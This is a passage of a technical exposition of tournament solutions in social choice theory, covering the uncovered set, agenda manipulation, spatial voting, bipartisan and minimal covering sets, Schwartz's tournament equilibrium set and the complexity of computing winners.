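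This proves the theorem only for five alternatives. To extend it to more, suppose a suitable rule existed for m + 1 alternatives. Restricting that rule to tournaments in which one fixed alternative loses to all the others gives a suitable rule for m alternatives, because the rule never elects the fixed alternative, and the fixed alternative does not affect which others are uncovered. Repeating this step would give a suitable rule for five alternatives, but no such rule exists.

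An answer that comes from millions of clauses is hard to trust, so Brandt and Geist looked for a small subset of the clauses that is already contradictory but becomes satisfiable if any one clause is removed. Running the extraction program on the full formula gave 55 clauses. They got this down to 16, few enough to turn into an ordinary proof, by using random samples of 50 tournaments instead.

That proof first considers Moon's tournament. Neutrality requires the rule to elect all or none of x, y and z, so there are seven possible sets of winners. Six of them would let a voter gain by lying. For example, if the rule elected only q, a voter with the ranking x y z p q could make p the Condorcet winner. So the rule must elect all five alternatives. A similar argument shows that it must elect all of {q, x, y} after the lie in the example above, so that lie gives the voter a Fishburn gain. Seven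 voters are enough for every step, and it is unknown whether fewer would be enough.

A short proof is not always available. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, a 2026 paper about rules that return a whole ranking, reports an extracted proof of more than 20 pages that applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. The paper therefore also verifies the theorem, including the induction, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so readers have to trust only that program and the formal statement of the axioms.

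Another approach is to check the solver's work and the formula separately. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026), which settled an open problem about dividing goods fairly, used one program to check the solver's proof that the formula is unsatisfiable and Lean 4 to verify that the formula expresses the intended problem. The second check matters because a correct proof about the wrong formula would not answer the original question.

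### The price of resisting manipulation

The top cycle allows no Fishburn gains, and Brandt and Lederer used this property to characterize it. They also prove a more general theorem about neutral rules that depend only on margins, give the same result when every voter is duplicated, and can elect each alternative alone. If such a rule allows no Fishburn gains, every winner beats every alternative outside the set of winners. In the running example, the uncovered set {a, b, c, d} does not meet this condition because e beats b.

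A rule that uses the full ballots can do better. Brandt and Lederer discuss one that first removes every alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative, and then takes the top cycle of the rest. It is Pareto-optimal and allows no Fishburn gains. In the running example, it elects all five alternatives with the original ballots, but with the second set, which has the same graph, it removes e and elects the other four. Reversing the two steps makes the rule manipulable.

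The table compares the uncovered set with the two main rival rules so far, for tournaments with any number of alternatives.

| Property | Copeland | Uncovered set | Top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | no | yes | yes |
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes |
| Stability | no | no | yes |
| Composition-consistency | no | yes | no |
| No Kelly gains | no | yes | yes |
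| No Fishburn gains | no | no | yes |

### Are the axioms compelling?

Expansion assumes that objections to an alternative do not accumulate when sets are combined. In the running example, d ties with a and b in one three-cycle and with a and c in another. Each cycle includes only one alternative that beats d, but the full tournament includes two.

This becomes extreme with more alternatives. Suppose there are 100, where x beats only z, z beats the other 98, and those 98 all beat x. Then x reaches every other alternative in at most two steps, so Moulin's conditions require a rule to elect x, although x loses 98 of its 99 comparisons. Copeland's rule elects z, which wins 98 of its 99.

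Whether this is absurd depends on what the 98 alternatives are. If they are minor variations on one proposal, there are really only three options, in a cycle, and electing x as one of several tied winners is reasonable. If they are 98 different proposals, x has a much weaker claim. The graph is the same in both cases, and the 98 alternatives form a component in it. Composition-consistency treats any component as a set of clones, whether or not its members are similar.

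Pareto optimality is hard to reject as a condition on ballots, but it requires more of majoritarian rules than respect for unanimous preferences. A majoritarian rule must reject e even with the original ballots, where one voter in three prefers e to a, because the voters in another profile with the same graph might all prefer a to e. The pairwise counts distinguish the two profiles, since a beats e by 2–1 in the original and 3–0 in the other. The argument for excluding covered alternatives is therefore strongest when only the graph is available.

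The case for the two manipulation axioms depends on voters not knowing how the chair will break ties. If they do know, they can predict a single winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Brandt and colleagues note that every rule that always picks one winner from the uncovered set or the top cycle can be manipulated. Ignorance of the tie-break is plausible if the chair's preferences are secret, but less so in a small committee whose members know one another well.

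Stability is attractive if the list of alternatives is partly accidental or open to strategic nominations. The uncovered set is the only tournament solution that satisfies both expansion and Pareto optimality, and it is not stable, so no tournament solution satisfies all three properties. The top cycle satisfies all but Pareto optimality, while the minimal covering set satisfies all but expansion and elects fewer alternatives.

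## What agendas and strategic voters can reach

Committees usually vote on proposals one after another rather than applying a tournament solution to a majority graph, and the order of the votes can decide the result. So it matters which alternatives can win under some order, and whether voters who look ahead can limit the power of whoever sets the order. Political scientists found that the uncovered set often bounds the outcomes that can be reached, though under narrower conditions than they first thought.

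### The amendment agenda

An amendment agenda puts the alternatives in a fixed order. The committee votes between the first two, then between the winner and the third, and so on to the end of the list. Brandt and colleagues associate this procedure with the Anglo-American legal tradition.

Sincere voters pick whichever of the two alternatives they prefer at each vote. In the running example, if the order is a, d, c, b, e, then d beats a, c beats d, b beats c, and e beats b. The committee chooses e, although a covers e and was the first alternative it discarded.

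Sophisticated voters know one another's preferences and look ahead. In the last round they vote sincerely, because there are no later votes to anticipate. If b reached that round, it would lose to e, so a vote for b one round earlier is in effect a vote for e. By reasoning backward in this way, voters can work out the result of every possible vote.

Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, argued that the way an agenda is constructed limits what majorities can achieve. Their 1984 journal version contains an algorithm that finds the sophisticated outcome without going through the whole tree of votes:

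1. Start with the alternative that enters the voting last, and write it down as the first entry.
2. Move to the alternative just before it in the order. If it beats every entry so far, it becomes the next entry. If not, repeat the previous entry.
3. Continue to the front of the order. The final entry is the outcome.

| Alternative | Entries it must beat | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| e | none | e |
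| b | e | e, because b loses to e |
| c | e | c |
| d | e, c | c, because d loses to c |
| a | e, c | a |

Sophisticated voters therefore elect a. The first vote is between a and d, but if d wins, c will be elected, so voters are in effect choosing between a and c. Voter 2, who ranks d first and c last, votes for a.

### Why a covered alternative cannot win

The final entry is the outcome, and it beats all the other entries because each new one had to beat those before it. Suppose the outcome were some x that z covers. Then z beats x and everything that x beats, so z beats every entry on the list. The algorithm must therefore have entered z when it reached it, which means x would have to beat z, a contradiction. So the outcome is never covered, whatever the order of the alternatives. Nicholas Miller stated this result in 1980.

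Sophisticated voters elect a in 56 of the 120 orders in the running example, d in 32, b in 24, c in 8 and e in none.

Even an uncovered alternative may be unable to win under any voting order. *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks 1985) identifies exactly which alternatives can win when voters are strategic. A set of alternatives is a chain if the majorities among its members rank them without a cycle, and a chain is maximal if adding any other alternative would create a cycle. An alternative wins under some order exactly when it is at the top of a maximal chain. The set of all such alternatives is now called the Banks set.

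For one direction of the proof, suppose x is at the top of a maximal chain, and the committee votes first on the alternatives outside the chain and then on the chain from top to bottom. The algorithm enters the whole chain, ending with x. Because the chain is maximal, no remaining alternative beats every member of it, so x wins. For the other direction, suppose x wins under some order. The entries form a chain with x at the top, and no alternative beats all of them, since the algorithm would have entered it. The chain may not be maximal, but any additions must go below x, so x is also at the top of a maximal chain.

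The running example has six maximal chains, each with three members. From top to bottom they are a b c, a e b, a c e, b c d, c d e and d a e. The Banks set is therefore {a, b, c, d}, the same as the uncovered set. Banks uses the same tournament, with the alternatives relabeled, to show that applying the uncovered set twice, which removes c, would exclude too much. Sophisticated voters elect c if the order is a, b, c, d, e.

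The two sets can differ only with seven or more alternatives. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven, relabelled here. Alternative p beats u, v and w, which form a cycle, and loses to x, y and z. Since u beats x, v beats y and w beats z, p reaches everything within two steps and is uncovered. But a chain with p at the top can include at most two of u, v and w, and one of x, y and z always beats p and both of those two. Alternative x beats v and w, y beats u and w, and z beats u and v, so p never wins.

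The Banks set is more sensitive to detail than the uncovered set. In a nine-alternative example from Banks, reversing one arc adds a member to the Banks set without changing the uncovered set. Deciding whether an alternative belongs to the Banks set is also computationally hard.

### Who decides what is on the agenda

The proof that covered alternatives lose assumes that the alternative covering them is on the agenda. A setter who can leave proposals out has more power. If b is the status quo, the setter can put only b and e to a vote, and e wins. If c or d is the status quo, the setter can add b and have the committee vote on it last, and e wins again. The alternative e is out of reach only when a is the status quo. In general, as Shepsle and Weingast showed, a setter who fixes the agenda in advance can get only outcomes that the status quo does not cover, which is a weaker limit than the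 uncovered set.

Parliamentary rules often require the status quo to enter the voting last. The final vote is then between the status quo and one other alternative, so a new proposal must beat the status quo directly to pass. If all five alternatives of the running example must also be on the agenda, the setter usually has no influence on the result. If a is the status quo, d wins whatever the order of the others. If b or c is the status quo, a wins, and if d is, b wins. The order matters only if e is the status quo, in which case a, c or d can win.

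### The successive agenda

Many parliaments, especially in countries with civil-law systems, use a different procedure. The committee votes to accept or reject each alternative, one at a time. The first to get a majority wins, and if all the others fail, the last one on the list wins.

Suppose the order is e, b, c, d, a. If voting reached d, a majority would accept it, because rejecting it would lead to a. One step earlier, a majority would accept c, because rejecting it would lead to d. Likewise, a majority would accept b over c and e over b. Sophisticated voters therefore accept e at the first vote, even though a is on the agenda and covers e.

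Strategic voting under a successive agenda elects the same alternative as sincere voting under an amendment agenda in the reverse order. Both can elect any member of the top cycle but no outsider, because no outsider can beat a member once it is ahead. To elect a particular member, the agenda setter puts the outsiders first in the amendment order, then lists the members along a majority cycle that includes them all, so that each beats the one before it and the desired winner comes last.

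Foresight confines a committee to the uncovered set under the amendment procedure because the committee must still vote between each surviving alternative and every later one. Under a successive agenda, the committee never votes between the accepted proposal and those further down the list, so foresight alone does not guarantee an outcome in the uncovered set.

Any binary tree of votes defines an agenda, and the set of alternatives it can reach depends on the tree. Moulin proved in 1986 that no family of such trees reaches exactly the Copeland winners. Horan proved in 2013 that some family reaches exactly the uncovered set. The proof does not construct that family, and Brandt and colleagues knew of no explicit example.

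### Majority paths through policy space

In the spatial model, each policy is a point, such as a pair of spending levels. Each voter has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers policies closer to it. The number of voters is odd in what follows.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) proved that, with at least two dimensions and no unbeaten point, a path of majority victories leads from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended this result to much more general preferences. An unbeaten point requires a symmetry among the voters' ideal points that almost never holds exactly.

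Three voters with ideal points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to see how such a path works. Start at (0.3, 0.3), inside their triangle. Its mirror image across the line through the second and third voters is (0.7, 0.7), and both of these voters are indifferent between the two points. If the new proposal stops just short of the mirror image, both prefer it, and it wins 2–1. The setter can now reflect across the horizontal axis, on which the first two voters lie, then across the vertical axis, and then across the sloping line again. Ignoring the small shortfalls, the path is

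(0.3, 0.3) → (0.7, 0.7) → (0.7, −0.7) → (−0.7, −0.7) → (1.7, 1.7) → (1.7, −1.7) → (−1.7, −1.7) → (2.7, 2.7).

After seven votes the committee is at a policy that all three voters like less than the one they started with.

This gives the setter enormous power, but only under demanding assumptions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) set these out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be able to make as many proposals as necessary, however far apart. Voters must be sincere or unable to foresee later votes. They must also vote for tiny improvements. If the first proposal above is (0.69, 0.69), it brings the two voters who support it only about 0.005 closer to their ideal points. Feld and Grofman show that stability still isn't guaranteed if voters ignore only small enough differences, but some central policies become unbeatable once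 voters ignore large enough ones.

### The yolk

A median line has at most half of the ideal points on each side. The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If all median lines pass through one point, the yolk is that point, and the point is unbeaten. With three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle formed by their ideal points. In the example, its center is about (0.29, 0.29) and its radius r is about 0.29.

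The yolk limits how far each vote can move policy outward. Suppose y beats or ties x. Take the median line perpendicular to the line through x and y. At least half of the voters are on this median line or on its far side from x, and y can be no further along than the mirror image of x across it. Since the median line passes within r of the yolk's center, reflecting x across it can increase the distance from the center by at most 2r. So a successful proposal is never more than 2r further from the center than the policy it replaces.

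In the example, getting from (0.3, 0.3) to (2.7, 2.7) takes at least six votes, and the path above took seven. If the yolk's radius were a tenth as large, covering the same distance would take at least 58 votes.

The same fact bounds the uncovered set. Every point that beats or ties the yolk's center lies within 2r of it. A point x more than 4r from the center loses to every point within 2r of the center, because a successful proposal cannot be more than 2r further out than the policy it replaces. So x loses to the center and to everything that beats or ties the center, which means the center covers x. All uncovered points therefore lie within 4r of the center.

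McKelvey found this bound, and Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) reduced it to 3.7 radii in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*. They found by computer that a point 0.4r from the center covers any point at least 3.7r from the center in the opposite direction. They also proved that no circle smaller than the yolk can contain the whole uncovered set.

For three voters, they describe the set exactly. A corner of the triangle is uncovered if and only if its angle is at least 60 degrees. In the right triangle above, the uncovered set leaves out small areas near the two 45-degree corners. In an equilateral triangle, every Pareto-optimal policy is uncovered. If the triangle is almost flat, only policies near the middle voter's ideal point are uncovered. They also prove that the Banks set and the uncovered set coincide for three voters in the plane, and conjecture that this holds for any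 number of voters.

The yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows, so the bound is most useful for large electorates. But this depends on how the voters are distributed. If 1,001 voters form three tight clusters of similar size at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set still includes nearly the whole triangle.

### One set for several institutions

McKelvey used these results to answer the pessimism that his own 1976 theorem had caused. His *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986) shows that three quite different institutions produce outcomes in the uncovered set: competition between two candidates, cooperative bargaining in a small committee, and sophisticated voting on an agenda that the legislators build themselves. Voters only have to prefer any compromise between two policies they like equally to either of those policies,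 and need not judge policies by distance.

Suppose two candidates each adopt one of the five alternatives as a platform and care only about winning. The table compares how a and e do against every platform the opponent might choose.

| Opponent's platform | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with platform a | tie | win | win | loss | win |
| Result with platform e | loss | win | loss | loss | tie |

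Platform a never does worse than e and sometimes does better, so e is dominated. Any covered platform is dominated in the same way by the platform that covers it. This gives candidates a reason to avoid covered platforms, but a weak one if they are sure the opponent will choose b or d, since a and e do equally well against those. It also doesn't help them choose among uncovered platforms. When every platform is beaten by another, no pair of fixed platforms is an equilibrium, because a candidate who isn't winning can always switch to a platform that beats the opponent's.

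With finitely many alternatives, McKelvey's uncovered set contains the platforms that candidates randomize over in equilibrium. McKelvey conjectured the same for spatial models. Duggan reports that Banks, Duggan and Le Breton confirmed this in 2002, but nobody knew whether such equilibria always exist in those models. In 2006 Duggan and Jackson showed that they do exist if voters act strategically and the behavior of indifferent voters is chosen suitably, but then only the deep uncovered set is sure to contain the platforms. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton also found an error in one of McKelvey's 1986 proofs, meant to show that the different versions of the uncovered set nearly coincide in spatial models. Duggan thinks the claim is true under reasonable conditions, but it was still unproved in 2011.

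One standard prediction for bargaining is a von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set, in which no member beats another and each outsider loses to some member. Every member of a stable set is uncovered. If x covered a member v, then x would beat v, so x would be an outsider and some member w would beat x. But everything that beats x also beats v, so w would beat v, which contradicts stability. In the three-voter example, the stable set consists of the three points where the yolk touches the triangle, (0.5, 0.5) and roughly (0.29, 0) and (0, 0.29). Each is a compromise between two voters at the expense of the third. Many majority graphs have no stable set, however. In a tournament, no two alternatives tie, so a stable set can have only one member, which must be a Condorcet winner.

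In a legislature that builds its own agenda, someone can stop a covered policy from winning under an amendment agenda by adding the policy that covers it. This may fail if a chair or committee controls which proposals reach the floor.

### A setter who proposes as the voting goes along

So far the voters have known the whole agenda before they voted. If the setter reveals proposals one at a time, they can look ahead only by predicting what the setter will do. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, prove that even voters who can predict this are often not safe from the kind of path McKelvey described.

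In one model of agenda setting, a setter proposes a replacement for the current default in each of a fixed number of rounds, and the voters choose between the two. The default after the last round becomes policy. Neither the setter nor the voters can commit to future decisions. The situation is called "manipulable" if, for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. With enough rounds, the setter gets their favorite policy from every initial default if and only if the situation is manipulable.

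The three voters of the running example now face an outside setter, who ranks the alternatives e b d a c. This situation is manipulable because the setter and a majority both prefer d to a, b to both c and d, and e to b. The table gives the final result for each default and number of remaining rounds.

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | d | b | e |
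| b | e | e | e |
| c | b | e | e |
| d | b | e | e |
| e | e | e | e |

With a as the initial default and three rounds to go, the setter proposes d. If the voters reject it, a remains the default and the final result is b. If they accept it, the final result is e. Voters 2 and 3 prefer e to b, so d passes. The setter then proposes b, and finally e. Voter 2 prefers a to e, but rejecting d would lead to b, not a.

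The committee starts at a, which covers e, yet ends at e. No amendment agenda fixed in advance could have produced this result. If the setter ranked a second, just below e, the situation would not be manipulable. Only d beats a, and the setter would not want to move to d, so the committee would stay at a.

Ali and colleagues show that the usual spatial model is almost always manipulable with three or more dimensions, but typically not with one or two. A setter therefore has a reason to bundle unrelated issues. Problems in which the setter can offer side payments are also manipulable, and under majority rule three rounds are then enough. The theorem requires everyone to know the preferences of the setter and the voters and to reason correctly through all the rounds. Experiments can test whether people look that far ahead.

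The deadline is essential to the setter's power, which was much weaker in earlier models with the same kind of setter but no final round, because decisions could always be reconsidered. *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen 2012) studies an open-ended process with no monopoly setter. Any majority can replace the status quo, and the process ends when no majority wants to continue. Voters judge each move by the final outcome it will lead to.

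The possible final outcomes in this model form a set C with a stricter two-step property than the uncovered set. In a tournament, each member of C must reach every other alternative in at most two steps, and any intermediate step must also be in C, so every outcome is uncovered. In the running example, the only such set is {a, b, d}. Alternative e is excluded because it is covered, and c because it reaches b only through e. With ties, Vartiainen proves that the outcomes lie in the deep uncovered set. What happens after a majority departs from the expected path depends on which policies the group has already rejected. If behavior could depend only on the current status quo, the outcomes would have to form a stable set, which might not exist.

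## Smaller winner sets and the cost of computing them

In the running example, the uncovered set eliminates only e, so the committee still has to choose among four alternatives. The set is also unstable, since c is uncovered only because e, a losing alternative, is on the ballot. Several tournament solutions choose from within the uncovered set, and some of them are stable. But by Moulin's theorem, any solution narrower than the uncovered set violates expansion. Some of the narrower solutions are also much harder to compute.

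### The minimal covering set

Bhaskar Dutta proposed the minimal covering set in 1988. A set B is a covering set if every alternative x outside B is covered in the tournament restricted to B and x. The committee can then reject each outsider by comparing it with the members of B alone. The set of all alternatives is trivially a covering set. Dutta proved that every tournament has exactly one minimal covering set, meaning a covering set that contains no smaller one, and that all of this set's members are uncovered in the full tournament.

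In the running example, this set is {a, b, d}. If we add c, b covers it, because c beats only d, while b beats both c and d. If we add e, a covers it, as in the full tournament.

No set with one or two members works. Let x be the only member, or the member that beats the other. An outsider that beats x is uncovered when added to the set, because it either beats every member or forms a three-cycle with them. So x would have to beat every outsider, which would make it a Condorcet winner, but the example has none. The three-cycle a, c, d also fails. When b is added, it beats c and d and reaches a through d, so it is uncovered.

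The same idea works with other rules in place of the uncovered set. Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, starts from any tournament solution and looks for minimal sets B such that the solution never selects an outside alternative when it is added to B. A solution that excludes only Condorcet losers gives the top cycle, and the uncovered set gives Dutta's set. The Banks set, which contains the alternatives that can win under some amendment agenda, gives the "minimal extending set".

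The minimal covering set can exclude the alternative with the most wins. Suppose that in the running example three versions of d replace d and three versions of e replace e, with each trio forming a cycle. Then c beats six of the other eight alternatives, more than any other alternative does. But the minimal covering set is composition-consistent, so replacing d and e with trios does not change whether c is included, and the set consists of a, b and the three versions of d. Whether this is reasonable depends, as in the earlier example of 98 alternatives, on whether each trio is really a single proposal.

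### The bipartisan set

The bipartisan set consists of the alternatives over which two parties competing for a majority would randomize. In the majority game, each party picks an alternative without knowing the other's choice. A party receives 1 if its alternative beats the other's, −1 if it loses, and 0 if both pick the same one. The game is symmetric, so neither party can guarantee itself an expected payoff above 0. A lottery over alternatives is therefore optimal if its expected payoff is at least 0 against every alternative the opponent might pick.

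The table shows a party's payoff in the running example from picking a, b or d. The last column gives its expected payoff from picking each with probability 1/3.

| Opponent's choice | Payoff from a | Payoff from b | Payoff from d | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| d | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last column has no negative entry, so the lottery is optimal. It is also the only optimal lottery. A party that gave c or e any weight would lose on average to an opponent using this lottery. If only a, b and d have weight, the payoff is d's weight minus b's against a, a's weight minus d's against b, and b's weight minus a's against d. These payoffs sum to 0 and none may be negative, so all three are 0 and the weights are equal. The bipartisan set is therefore {a, b, d}.

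Two groups of researchers proved independently in the 1990s that every tournament has a unique optimal lottery. To see why, suppose there are two optimal lotteries, and let k be the number of alternatives with positive weight in at least one of them. Each lottery must earn exactly 0 against all k of these, because otherwise it would earn a positive amount against itself or the other lottery. So both solve the same k linear equations, whose coefficients are 0 on the diagonal and 1 or −1 elsewhere. Modulo 2, the coefficients off the diagonal are all 1, and the rank of such a system is k if k is even and k − 1 if k is odd. If k were even, the only solution would be zero, which is not a lottery. So k is odd and all solutions are multiples of one another. Since the weights must sum to 1, the two lotteries are the same. This also proves that the bipartisan set always has an odd number of members.

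A covered alternative is never in the bipartisan set, because the platform that covers it dominates it. The bipartisan set is always contained in the minimal covering set.

The weights do not measure how strong the alternatives are. Brandt and colleagues note that electing only the alternatives with the highest probability would violate monotonicity, although the bipartisan set itself is monotonic. A group could also use the lottery directly to pick a winner. Optimal lotteries are called maximal lotteries, and we can also define them with margins as payoffs. For Condorcet's 60 voters, this version gives A a 60% chance, B 25% and C 15%, although Kemeny's rule elects B. With only the arcs as payoffs, each candidate has a one-third chance. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, mention that recent work on learning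 from human preferences targets the same equilibrium.

With majority ties, several lotteries may be optimal. The usual generalization, the essential set, contains every alternative with positive weight in at least one of them. In the four-voter version of the running example, where only the arcs from d to a and from e to b remain, the essential set is {c, d, e}.

The case for the bipartisan set rests mainly on stability. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) proved that no stable tournament solution always chooses a subset of the bipartisan set and sometimes a smaller one. Their proof reverses every comparison involving one alternative x and leaves the rest of the tournament unchanged. A stable solution must choose x before the reversal, after it, or both times. The bipartisan set contains x exactly once, because x belongs to it if and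 only if x wins more often than it loses against a random pick from the optimal lottery over the other alternatives. In the running example, the optimal lottery over c's rivals puts 1/3 on each of a, b and d. Since c beats only d, it is not in the bipartisan set, but with its comparisons reversed it would beat a and b and be in the set. Now suppose a narrower stable solution left out some x that the bipartisan set contains. After the reversal, the bipartisan set no longer contains x, so the narrower solution leaves x out again, which contradicts its stability.

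### The tournament equilibrium set

In 1990 the political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed a solution based on the idea that some defeats matter more than others. The serious challengers of an alternative y are the winners when Schwartz's rule is applied to the alternatives that beat y. A nonempty set is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers of each of its members. Schwartz's solution, the tournament equilibrium set, is the union of the minimal retentive sets, meaning those that contain no smaller retentive set. The definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because the alternatives that beat y never include y and so form a smaller tournament.

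| Alternative | Dominators | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, e | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c, d |

A retentive set that contains a must also contain d, and therefore b. The only serious challenger to b is a, so {a, b, d} is retentive. Any retentive set that contains c or e must also contain a, and therefore b and d, so {a, b, d} is the only minimal retentive set. With up to five alternatives, the tournament equilibrium set and the bipartisan set are always the same.

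Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has a unique minimal retentive set. Later work showed that the conjecture is equivalent to each of several desirable properties of his rule, including monotonicity and stability. For two decades, the evidence seemed to support the conjecture. Researchers checked all tournaments with up to 12 alternatives, and billions of random ones with up to 50, and found no counterexample.

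Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues (2011) disproved the conjecture in *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz*, published in a journal in 2013. Their proof uses chains, the cycle-free sets that also define the Banks set. They need a tournament divided into two parts, A and B, such that for every chain within A or within B, some alternative beats all its members.

Let A be a tournament on 2¹⁵ = 32,768 alternatives in which no chain has more than 30 members. Such a tournament exists because, if coin tosses decide the arcs, the expected number of chains with 31 members is less than one. For every chain in A, put one alternative in B that beats the members of the chain and loses to the rest of A. B then has at most 2⁴⁵⁰ members, and by the same coin-toss argument its arcs can be arranged so that no chain in B has more than 900 members. Each member of B beats at most 30 members of A, so the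 members of a chain in B together beat at most 27,000. At least 5,768 members of A remain, and each of these beats the whole chain.

Now take two copies of this tournament. Let every alternative in the second copy beat those in the same part of the first copy and lose to those in the other part. Suppose some v in the first copy had a serious challenger u in the second. The tournament equilibrium set is contained in the Banks set, so u would be at the top of a maximal chain among v's dominators. The chain's members from the first copy, together with v, lie in a single part because u beats them all. So some w in the first copy beats all of them. The chain's members from the second copy also lie in a single part, so w either beats them all or loses to them all. In both cases w can be added to the chain, which contradicts its being maximal. Every serious challenger of an alternative in the first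 copy is therefore also in the first copy. The same holds for the second copy, so each copy contains its own minimal retentive set.

The argument proves that a counterexample with about 10¹³⁶ alternatives exists but doesn't construct one. Brandt and Seedig (2013) gave one with 24 alternatives in *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets*. This is the tournament mentioned earlier that five voters can produce. It consists of two copies of a 12-alternative tournament, each divided into halves of six and joined in the way just described.

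The later paper on stable solutions explains how Brandt and colleagues found it. A computer search turned up a tournament on 13 alternatives in which Schwartz's rule rejects one alternative, x, and elects the other 12, both before and after all of x's comparisons are reversed. They removed x, made two copies of the remaining 12, and joined the copies so that each member of one compares with the members of the other exactly as x did, either before or after the reversal. So if any one member of the second copy is added to the first, the rule elects the 12 members of the first. A stable rule would then have to elect exactly those 12 from all 24 alternatives. By the same argument, it would also have to elect exactly the 12 members of the second copy, which is impossible, so Schwartz's rule is not stable.

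Because the conjecture is false, Schwartz's rule is neither monotonic nor stable, and comparisons between losing alternatives can change its outcome. The rule is still composition-consistent, and it is still Pareto-optimal because it elects only uncovered alternatives. In *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016), Yang proved the conjecture for several special classes of tournaments. Yang also verified it for up to 14 alternatives, so the smallest counterexample has between 15 and 24. With 14 or fewer alternatives, Schwartz's rule therefore has all of these properties.

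Brandt conjectured that the minimal extending set is always unique. The tournament with 10¹³⁶ alternatives disproves this conjecture too, but the one with 24 alternatives does not, and nobody has found a concrete counterexample.

### Finding a winner and recognizing one

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most theorists believe that NP-complete problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

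The uncovered set can be computed in polynomial time, because the matrix test needs little more than one matrix multiplication. That multiplication takes on the order of m^2.38 steps with the fastest method that Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein cite. Finding the Copeland winners or the top cycle takes on the order of m² steps, the same order as reading the graph. Computing the bipartisan set requires solving a system of linear inequalities, for which fast methods exist.

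Computing the minimal covering set does not require the search through all 2ᵐ subsets that its definition suggests. The procedure starts with the bipartisan set, which is always contained in the minimal covering set. It then finds every alternative outside the current set that would be uncovered if it alone were added. If there are none, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it computes the bipartisan set of those alternatives, adds its members to the current set and repeats. In the running example, the procedure stops immediately.

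Finding a member of the Banks set is much easier than recognizing one. Shepsle and Weingast's algorithm computes the sophisticated outcome of any amendment agenda, and that outcome is always in the Banks set. But Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a given alternative is in the set is NP-complete.

Brandt and colleagues give a proof that turns a logical formula into a tournament. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and it can be made true if some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The tournament has a group of three alternatives for each clause, one for each term, and a group with a single alternative between consecutive clauses. A designated alternative d beats all of these. Each group also has a guard, which beats d and every group except its own. If a chain topped by d skips a group, that group's guard can be added on top, so d is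 at the top of a maximal chain only if the chain includes a member of every group. Such a chain cannot contain both "p" and "not p", because they would form a cycle with a single alternative between their clauses. So d is a Banks winner exactly when a term can be picked from each clause without contradiction, that is, when the formula can be made true.

Slater's rule is harder still. Showing that x is a Slater winner requires a ranking with x on top and a proof that no other ranking reverses fewer arcs, and there is no obvious short certificate for the second part. The handbook chapter by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein listed the exact difficulty as an open question. Recognizing a Slater winner is now known to be complete for Θ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP. Θ₂ᵖ consists of the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of questions to a device that answers any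 NP problem.

These problems are hard even with few voters. Recognizing a winner is NP-hard for the Banks set with five voters, for the tournament equilibrium set with seven, and for Slater's rule with 13. The difficulty depends on the number of alternatives, so a committee with ten proposals can compute any of these sets.

### A recursion that evaluates formulas

Researchers had known since 2008 that deciding whether an alternative is in the tournament equilibrium set is NP-hard. They also knew that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In November 2026 Dickey and Terzoglou proved that it is PSPACE-complete. Therefore, unless NP and PSPACE are the same class, no general method can give every winner a short certificate that is quick to check.

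The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to evaluate a formula with quantifiers, such as "for every value of p there is a value of q that makes every clause true". The proof translates such a formula into a tournament in which a designated alternative wins exactly when the formula is true.

It starts with a second graph on the same alternatives, which has an arrow from each serious challenger to the alternative it challenges. If some alternative, the root, can reach all the others along these arrows, the winners are the root and every alternative from which arrows lead back to it. In the running example, a can serve as the root because it reaches b, c and e directly and d through b. Arrows lead back to a from d, and from b through d. From c they lead only to e, and from e they lead nowhere, so the winners are a, b and d.

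Each variable in the formula has one alternative for each of its occurrences. The variable is true if these alternatives are kept and false if they are deleted. Each quantifier has to combine the results for both values of its variable. The construction does this by adding six alternatives around a single copy of the tournament, because a separate copy for each value would double the size at every quantifier.

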